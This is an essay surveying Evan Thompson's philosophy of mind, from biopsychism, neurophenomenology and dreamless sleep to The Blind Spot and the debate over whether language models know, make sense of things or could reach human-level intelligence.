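Some biologists think the behaviour of cells is evidence that they feel. Arthur Reber and František Baluška argue that bacteria learn, remember and respond flexibly, and that without feeling they could manage only fixed reflexes. Thompson asks why flexible behaviour should need feeling if sense-making already explains it. Reber and Baluška also point out that anaesthetics, which make people unconscious, make some single-celled organisms unresponsive. But anaesthetics have many effects on cells, so a cell could stop responding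 without losing any feeling.

Thompson once held that only animals with nervous systems are conscious. In 2004 and in *Mind in Life*, he argued that to experience something is to be able to form intentions about it, and that a single cell has no such access to its own sense-making. He now thinks this argument confused having a feeling with recognizing the feeling as one's own. He had also argued that awareness of oneself seems to require a nervous system, but he now says this skips the question of whether a swimming bacterium senses its own movement. Finally, he had argued that if cells were conscious, it would be hard to relate consciousness to the unconscious processes that regulate life. He now says this overlooked the difference between feeling and a more reflective kind of consciousness.

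He concludes that neither side has won. The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka object that anyone who says a cell's stress responses involve feeling assumes this without arguing for it. Thompson allows the assumption if it leads to models and experiments that no one would otherwise have thought of. That is a fair test, but he doesn't report that biopsychism has passed it. He sounds more sympathetic when writing for a wider audience. In *What is Mind?*, an essay for the Mind and Life Institute, he recalls the biologist Lynn Margulis showing a film of microbes from a termite's gut, and says he couldn't help seeing them as sentient as he listened to her.

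Thompson also draws on the philosopher Hans Jonas's argument that "life can be known only by life". Someone who knew all of physics but had never been alive would see molecules in motion and miss the organism. People recognize an organism as a being with purposes because they are such beings themselves, and their own experience of being alive includes feeling. Thompson says the argument is about what makes life intelligible and can't settle whether a particular microbe feels. Even if people must draw on their own feelings to recognize a bacterium as alive, the bacterium need not share them. The continuity thesis therefore offers an account of how things come to matter to an organism, but leaves a gap between that and experience.

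### Neurophenomenology

In 1996 Varela responded to the gap by proposing neurophenomenology, a method in which trained first-person reports and brain measurements guide each other. He didn't expect another theory of the brain to close the gap by itself. Thompson explains that Varela wanted disciplined accounts of experience to help test claims about the brain, whereas neuroscientists had generally treated such accounts as background.

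Antoine Lutz, Jean-Philippe Lachaux and colleagues (2002) tried the method with four subjects in *Guiding the Study of Brain Dynamics by Using First-Person Data*. The subjects looked at a pattern of dots and pressed a button when they saw a three-dimensional shape emerge, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. In practice sessions they had learned to describe their state of mind just before the shape appeared, using their own categories, such as steadily ready, ready but distracted, and unprepared. Lutz and colleagues sorted the trials by these reports and analysed each group separately, whereas experimenters usually average over such differences as noise. Before the shape appeared, activity at the front of the head showed different patterns of synchrony depending on how ready the subjects said they had been. Subjects also responded faster when they were well prepared.

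The experiment suggests that reports from trained participants can explain some of the variation that averaging hides. It included only four people, too few to show how general the result is, and Thompson calls it a pilot study. The result is also a correlation, so it doesn't explain why any of these brain patterns should come with experience.

Thompson and Dennett disagreed about what such reports describe. Suppose someone says they are rotating an image in their mind. Dennett held that if the brain turns out to process no images, the report is a kind of unwitting fiction. Thompson replied that the person was describing how visualizing seems to them and had said nothing about the brain. Thompson has the better case here, since a description of an experience can be accurate without matching the format of the underlying neural processing. It can still be wrong in other ways, as when someone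 misremembers what they felt, and training may introduce other errors.

### Dreaming, dreamless sleep and the self

In *Waking, Dreaming, Being* (2015), Thompson extended this approach to sleep and dying. He proposed that people with long training in meditation, who can shift their attention reliably and describe the results precisely, are a new source of evidence about consciousness. He took the book's structure from the Upaniṣads, ancient Indian texts that distinguish waking, dreaming, deep sleep and a pure awareness that underlies or witnesses the other three. The book's central idea, as Thompson states it in *Précis of Waking, Dreaming, Being* (2016), is that the self is a process, not a thing.

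The process changes as a person falls asleep. As images drift past, the sense of being separate from the world dissolves. It returns in a dream, where the dreamer identifies with one character in an entirely imagined world. In a lucid dream, sleepers know that they are dreaming and can tell the self who dreams from the self in the dream. Thompson argues that dreaming is closer to spontaneous imagination than to delusional hallucination, a common description in neuroscience. He also argues that a lucid dreamer's deliberate actions affect the sleeping brain.

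Dreamless sleep is a harder case, because many scientists practically define consciousness as what disappears in it. Philosophers of the Indian Advaita Vedānta school argued that some awareness remains. In their view, people who wake and say they slept well and knew nothing could not remember this unless they had been aware of it in some way. The argument resembles the Buddhist memory argument that Thompson studied at Amherst, and it faces the same reply. Philosophers of the rival Nyāya school said people infer their peaceful sleep after waking, for instance from feeling rested. Thompson concludes that sleep science has not ruled out consciousness in dreamless sleep, and he cites preliminary evidence that meditators may gain access to it.

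In a commentary on his case, the philosopher Jennifer Windt suggested that experience in dreamless sleep might consist only of a sense of time, with no self and no objects. She also distinguished several kinds of dreamless sleep experience. In *Steps Toward a Neurophenomenology of Conscious Sleep*, Thompson welcomed both proposals as research tools. They make the hypothesis more precise, but it is hard to test. A sleeper who wakes and reports nothing may have experienced nothing or may have forgotten it, and a meditator who reports bare awareness may have learned to expect it.

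Thompson is more cautious about whether consciousness can exist without a body. He discussed the question in Dharamsala with the Dalai Lama, who holds that consciousness goes beyond the brain, and disagreed with him. In out-of-body experiences people seem to see themselves from above, but their bodies are there throughout, and electrical stimulation of the brain can produce similar experiences. He also found no convincing evidence that near-death experiences happen independently of the brain. Yet he rejects materialism. He argues that scientists can study consciousness only by using consciousness, so they can't explain it in terms of a physical world they have defined as containing no experience. That is a reason to question the definition, though a materialist can reply that having to use consciousness to study it doesn't settle what consciousness is made of.

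He also opposes what he calls "neuro-nihilism", the view that the self is an illusion created by the brain. He thinks the self is constructed but real, just as a dance is real although it exists only while someone is dancing it. McClelland thought *The Embodied Mind* should have made much the same revision, which Thompson had published two years before McClelland's review.

The philosopher of physics Bitbol (2015) admired the book's use of Indian and Tibetan sources and thought it avoided blending the traditions. Adam Frank, later Thompson's co-author, reviewed it for *The New York Times*. In a passage Thompson quotes on his website, Frank praised him for asking readers to withhold judgment on the big metaphysical questions and look at what experience shows.

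### Buddhist exceptionalism and death

Thompson is sympathetic to Buddhist philosophy but is not a Buddhist. In *Why I Am Not a Buddhist* (2020) he criticized "Buddhist exceptionalism", the belief that Buddhism is superior to other religions because it is uniquely rational and empirical, or that it is really a science of the mind. One of his targets was the journalist Robert Wright, who had argued in *Why Buddhism Is True* (2017) that evolutionary psychology supports Buddhism's diagnosis of human suffering.

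Thompson argued that this picture is a modern creation. Awakening and nirvana are religious ideals about how to live and what to hope for, and no experiment can confirm them. Modernizers who remove those ideals lose much of what made the practice Buddhist, but those who keep them can't claim that science has shown Buddhism to be true. He also argued that meditation can't serve as a neutral instrument, for the reasons that had led him to retract the 1991 book's claims about mindfulness.

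A defender of Wright's approach can drop the claim that science has vindicated Buddhism as a whole and still defend particular Buddhist claims one at a time. Someone who doesn't believe in rebirth can test whether watching a craving weakens it, and a useful claim doesn't become false because it came from a religion. Thompson's argument works against the broad claim but has less force against this narrower defense. He wanted Buddhism to take part in a conversation among many traditions, none of which starts with a privileged position.

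Thompson's website lists another book, *When Death Comes*, above *The Blind Spot*, his book with Frank and Gleiser. Death has interested him since the lamas and Zen teachers argued about it at Lindisfarne. In *Waking, Dreaming, Being*, he complained that medicine describes death as the body breaking down and leaves out what dying is like for the person. He valued the Tibetan Buddhist account of the self dissolving during death because it starts from that experience. In *Death* (2017), he called dying the ultimate transformative experience, because a person cannot know what it is like until it happens, and it changes how they experience themselves in ways they cannot fully grasp beforehand.

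## The Blind Spot and Thompson's claims about AI

Thompson wrote *The Blind Spot* (2024) with Adam Frank, an astrophysicist at the University of Rochester who had reviewed *Waking, Dreaming, Being*, and Marcelo Gleiser, a theoretical physicist. The three had set out their main ideas in a January 2019 essay for the online magazine Aeon. They now have a podcast named after the book, and Thompson told UBC that they hope to write a sequel.

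In the essay, Frank, Gleiser and Thompson (2019) criticized "scientific materialism", which combines the belief that science describes the world as it is apart from any observer with the belief that physical reality is all there is. They replied to the first that scientists never get outside experience, because they build models from observations and check predictions by perceiving the results. They challenged the second with a dilemma named after the philosopher Carl Hempel. If "physical" means what physical science describes today, the belief is false, because experience exists and physical science has no account of it. If it means what some finished physics will describe, the belief is empty, because nobody knows what that physics will contain.

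A materialist can try to escape the dilemma by saying that mind will not be among the basic ingredients of physics, whatever else physics comes to include. Frank and colleagues reject this as an attempt to decide by philosophy alone what physics can include. Still, the claim is definite and could turn out to be wrong, so it isn't empty.

*The Blind Spot* is named after the place where the optic nerve leaves the eye. People can't see anything there and don't notice the gap, but without the nerve they couldn't see at all. The authors think science similarly depends on experience and overlooks it.

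Their main example is temperature, which Thompson discussed in a podcast interview, Love & Philosophy's *Living Beyond the Blind Spot with Philosopher Evan Thompson* (2025). People first knew hot and cold through their bodies. They found that water freezes and boils at steady points, learned that these points shift with altitude, and used them to make thermometers. Physicists then developed the laws of thermodynamics and later redefined temperature as the average kinetic energy of particles. Thompson admires all of this, but he thinks people are mistaken when they add that the moving molecules are more fundamental than the felt warmth. They forget that "average molecular energy" means something to people only because of the experience they abstracted it from. He calls this mistake "surreptitious substitution", a term from the English translation of Husserl's late work on the crisis of the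 European sciences. It means substituting a method for the thing it was meant to study.

This is a good account of how people came to understand temperature, but it doesn't show that warmth is as basic as molecular motion. Molecules moved faster in some places than in others before any animal could feel the difference. Thompson accepts that atoms and electrons are real, and he says the book criticizes a philosophy that has become attached to science, not science itself. The philosopher Matthew Segall would like the authors to go further. He reports in Footnotes2Plato's *More Reflections on "The Blind Spot"* that they give consciousness priority in knowledge but do not claim that it is the ground of all being, a view a physicist could accept while still explaining warmth by molecules.

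### The argument in the chapter "Cognition"

Thompson thinks the computational view of mind rests on the same substitution. Researchers found that they could model some mental processes as computations under controlled conditions, and concluded that the mind is a computational system. He told Love & Philosophy that some early cyberneticians had been more careful. Warren McCulloch, a pioneer of neural networks, and Gregory Bateson both saw that scientists who study the mind use their own minds to do it.

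The chapter begins with symbolic AI, in which programmers write down facts and rules for a machine to apply. This works well in chess, where the rules define the legal moves, but everyday situations have no complete set of rules. A cook who smells smoke looks at the pan and ignores the curtains, unless the curtains are near the flame. A programmer can add a rule about curtains, but will then need rules about tea towels and open windows, and more rules for deciding which of these to consult. The cognitive scientist John Vervaeke calls the ability to pick out what matters from endless possibilities "relevance realization". Frank, Gleiser and Thompson argue that no AI system comes close to having this ability.

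Thompson argues that although neural networks learn without handwritten rules, people have already decided what matters, because they build the networks and train them on what he calls "pre-digested data". A large language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, but in his view only its users know that the token belongs to a language people speak to one another.

The chapter on life in *The Blind Spot* explains where relevance comes from by distinguishing two kinds of information. Claude Shannon's mathematical theory measures the first kind, without regard to what a message means. By that measure, a smoke alarm's signal is the same in an empty warehouse as in a house where a family is asleep, but it matters to the family because they could die. Frank and colleagues say that information of the second kind has meaning because it bears on a system's efforts to keep itself going,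 so relevance realization depends on sense-making.

They therefore sharply distinguish calculation from reasoning. Someone can calculate by following a procedure without knowing what the numbers stand for. Reasoning, as they describe it, takes place against a background that gives the procedure its point, and people have this background because they have bodies and grew up in a culture. The authors also argue that no computation could reproduce human intuition.

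The chapter conflates the practical problem of picking out the relevant facts with a problem about meaning, which is whether the machine cares about those facts. Picking them out is a skill that engineers can test for. A hired accountant may find every relevant entry in a company's books without caring what happens to the company. Thompson can answer that the accountant cares about something, such as being paid, and could never have learned the skill otherwise. That may be true of people, but it doesn't follow that every system must acquire the skill in the same way. Nor is it enough to point out that the network got its standards from its designers, since people get many of theirs from parents and teachers.

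The chapter's worry about daily life doesn't depend on any of this. *How Human Experience Makes Science Possible* (Frank, Gleiser and Thompson, 2025), an adapted extract, uses self-driving cars as its example. Companies run the cars inside mapped boundaries with extensive supporting infrastructure. Frank, Gleiser and Thompson say that people who take this for machine autonomy fail to see that people are refashioning their surroundings to suit the limits of a device. The worry is reasonable, and it would still be reasonable if the cars had minds. It is weaker as evidence that they don't, because that evidence would disappear if the cars could drive on ordinary roads without help.

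The chapter discusses adaptive resonance theory, Stephen Grossberg and Gail Carpenter's account of how a neural network can form its own categories without labelled examples. Segall took this to mean that the authors do not completely rule out artificial sense-making. But in the extract, the authors say only that research on such networks helps explain how sense-making works in agents that move about in a changing world. By the authors' own reasoning, a network can model sense-making without making sense of anything.

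### Tools and agents

A month before the book came out, Frank applied its argument to chatbots in an article for Big Think. He objected to calling their errors "hallucinations" because only something that has experience can hallucinate.

Thompson made the fuller argument later in 2024 with Noë and Mariel Goddu, a philosopher who also studies how children learn about causes. Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul had proposed in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that language models have "instrumental knowledge", which lets them work out the structure of a task, and that they may also have some of the worldly knowledge that people have. *LLMs don't know anything*, the reply by Goddu, Noë and Thompson, argues that a language model is a tool, like a map or an abacus. "The map does not know the way home," they wrote, because that knowledge belongs to the people who make and use the map.

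Goddu and colleagues also argued that prediction cannot amount to knowledge of causes. For example, someone who repeatedly sees coloured lights appear on a wall in the order green, yellow, red soon learns to predict the next colour, but may not know that the lights come from a traffic signal outside, or what would change the pattern. Psychologists normally use "instrumental knowledge" for what an animal learns by acting and seeing what happens. Goddu and colleagues think children get the idea of a cause in this way, from their own goal-directed actions and other people's. They conclude that a system that only predicts can't grasp what making a difference is, because it never makes a difference to anything.

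This argument is strong against a system that only watches, but weaker against AI agents, which use language models to take actions and respond to the results. An agent that changes one line of a program, runs it and sees a test fail has done something much closer to switching off the traffic signal than to watching the wall. Goddu and colleagues would deny that the agent has done anything, because it performs its users' tasks and has none of its own. The disagreement is then about what makes a task one's own, which the traffic light example can't settle.

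Something made for someone else's purposes can still be an agent. Shepherds bred sheepdogs to work for them, but the dogs are still the ones herding the sheep. The obvious difference from a map is that a dog has needs and can suffer. If that difference is what matters, the comparison with maps relies on the view that only living things have purposes of their own, so it is not a separate argument against machine minds.

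Andreas Matthias challenged the comparison on different grounds in *The Myth of Thinking Machines*, an exchange with Luka Zurkic in Daily Philosophy. He asked Microsoft's Copilot how it would feel to paint his bedroom bright red and how this might affect his sleep, and got a sensible answer. He argued that people have written so much about having a body that a model trained on their writing can use what they know. Matthias allowed that this may not be genuine understanding, but thought it good enough in practice. Thompson can accept nearly all of this. He told Love & Philosophy that the models produce remarkably readable text "by our lights" but have no lights of their own. He said that people have taken the statistical patterns of language out of a setting in which speakers have bodies and concerns, and then forgotten the setting.

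In the same interview he called the question of whether such models could be sentient "completely confused", since an abstract statistical model can't care about anything. He was less dismissive about bacteria in *Could All Life Be Sentient?*, where he let an unproved assumption stand if it led to good experiments. His reason for the difference is that bacteria maintain themselves and language models don't. But he also says that sense-making does not establish feeling, and it would take a further argument to show that a lack of sense-making rules feeling out. He also complained, fairly, about how much energy the models use compared with a human brain, but their energy use isn't evidence either way about their minds.

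### From "current architecture" to "never"

In 2024 Thompson discussed the book with Segall at the California Institute of Integral Studies. According to Segall's summary in *Dialogue with Evan Thompson about "The Blind Spot"*, on Footnotes2Plato, both argued that today's AI systems are not intelligent and will not become conscious, at least with "anything like their current architecture". That qualification is in Segall's words, and it leaves open whether a very different kind of machine could become conscious.

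*Why AI will never be able to acquire human-level intelligence* appeared as a letter in *Nature* in January 2025. Zurkic, in Daily Philosophy, attributes it to Muñoz, Bernacer, Noë and Thompson. By his account, the letter argues that language models will never reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning ability as broad as a person's, because they have no bodies and cannot replicate the biological foundation of human intelligence.

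The title goes further than the dialogue because it doesn't limit the type of machine and it denies human-level intelligence, whereas Segall's qualification concerned consciousness. It also goes further than the argument Zurkic reports, because language models' lack of embodiment is a reason to doubt them but not to doubt a robot that has to find its own energy and repair its own parts. In 2011 Thompson himself was unsure whether a system without living parts could be autonomous.

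"Never" is easier to defend if "AI" means any computing system that isn't alive and intelligence requires a mind, because it then follows from the thesis of *Only Life*. But that thesis doesn't rule out artificial minds. If chemists built a cell from scratch that produced itself and adapted to its surroundings, it would be alive by Thompson's definition, and he would have no objection in principle to its descendants having minds.

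### Froese's dilemma

Some of the sharpest criticism has come from Tom Froese, a cognitive scientist in Okinawa who works within the enactive tradition. In 2023 he took Thompson's side in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, which he wrote with Durt and Fuchs. He changed his position in *Sense-Making Reconsidered*, a response to the chapter on cognition.

Enactivists had long held that a system without a living being's perspective could not use language competently, but language models now do. Froese concludes that enactivists must accept either that the models make sense of things without a living body, or that fluent language doesn't require sense-making. He thinks the chapter was persuasive largely because earlier AI had failed, especially at common sense, and that language models have overcome this problem in practice. He also thinks separating competence from sense-making would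 undermine the authors' claim that human cognition is bound up with lived experience. So he accepts the models as a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker, embodied through technology.

Thompson's remarks about readable text suggest that he would instead say fluent language doesn't need sense-making. This answer would weaken his position less than Froese believes. Two systems can produce the same result in different ways, as a child and a pocket calculator do when they multiply. Human speech may depend on lived experience even if a machine can produce similar sentences from an enormous record of what people have said. The machine would still depend on human experience indirectly, through that record. But Thompson would have to give up language as a test of whether a machine makes sense of the world, which means that the clumsy conversation of older machines never showed that they didn't.

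Froese's own choice also creates a problem. In Thompson's theory, things matter to a cell because it will fall apart if it stops regulating itself. A language model doesn't begin to decay when it gives a bad answer, so to call it a sense-maker, Froese needs either another account of how anything can go well or badly for it or a definition of sense-making that doesn't require that. He sees the task as an opportunity for enactivists to find out which parts of their theory apply only to organic life.

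### What performance can refute

In 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argued in a *Nature* Comment that current language models already have general intelligence. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they pointed out that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. They also answered several objections close to Thompson's, including that the models understand only words and lack agency. Johnson, writing for the University of California, mentions an experiment by other researchers at San Diego in which judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they took the actual humans for human.

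Other evidence comes from AI systems' performance on work tasks. The evaluation organization METR measures the length of task a system can complete about half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. Most of the tasks involve software. In March 2025 the best models could complete tasks of about an hour, and that figure has grown rapidly since. To finish a long software job, a system must repeatedly pick out which files, errors and possible next steps matter.

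These results count heavily against any claim that machines without bodies can't do such things. If "human-level intelligence" means doing intellectual work as well as people do, the letter's "never" is a prediction that has already failed on a growing range of tasks. The same goes for relevance realization, if it means the practical skill of finding what matters. Robots that coped in unprepared surroundings would likewise answer the point about self-driving cars.

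No score can show that a model cares about its task or feels anything while doing it. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects that Chen and his colleagues rely on functionalism, the theory Thompson had argued about with Dennett. A functionalist, who thinks a mind is whatever plays the right role, will take the models' behaviour as strong evidence of a mind. Thompson denies that playing the role is enough, so better behaviour won't persuade him that they have minds. But then he can't cite a chatbot's mistakes as evidence for his view, and he needs a separate argument that life is necessary for mind. His theory explains how things can matter to organisms, but it doesn't show that they can matter only to organisms.

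It also barely addresses danger. Thompson takes no position on AI risk, alignment or regulation in his remarks on language models to Love & Philosophy or in the reply to Yildirim and Paul, which mentions risks only in a parenthesis. Zurkic, however, argued from similar premises in Daily Philosophy that fear of thinking machines is ungrounded because nobody can manufacture a replica of the human mind. Matthias replied that people sensibly fear atomic bombs, which don't replicate minds either. He expected the worst harm to come from machines with no purposes of their own, because they would carry out a dictator's orders without objecting.
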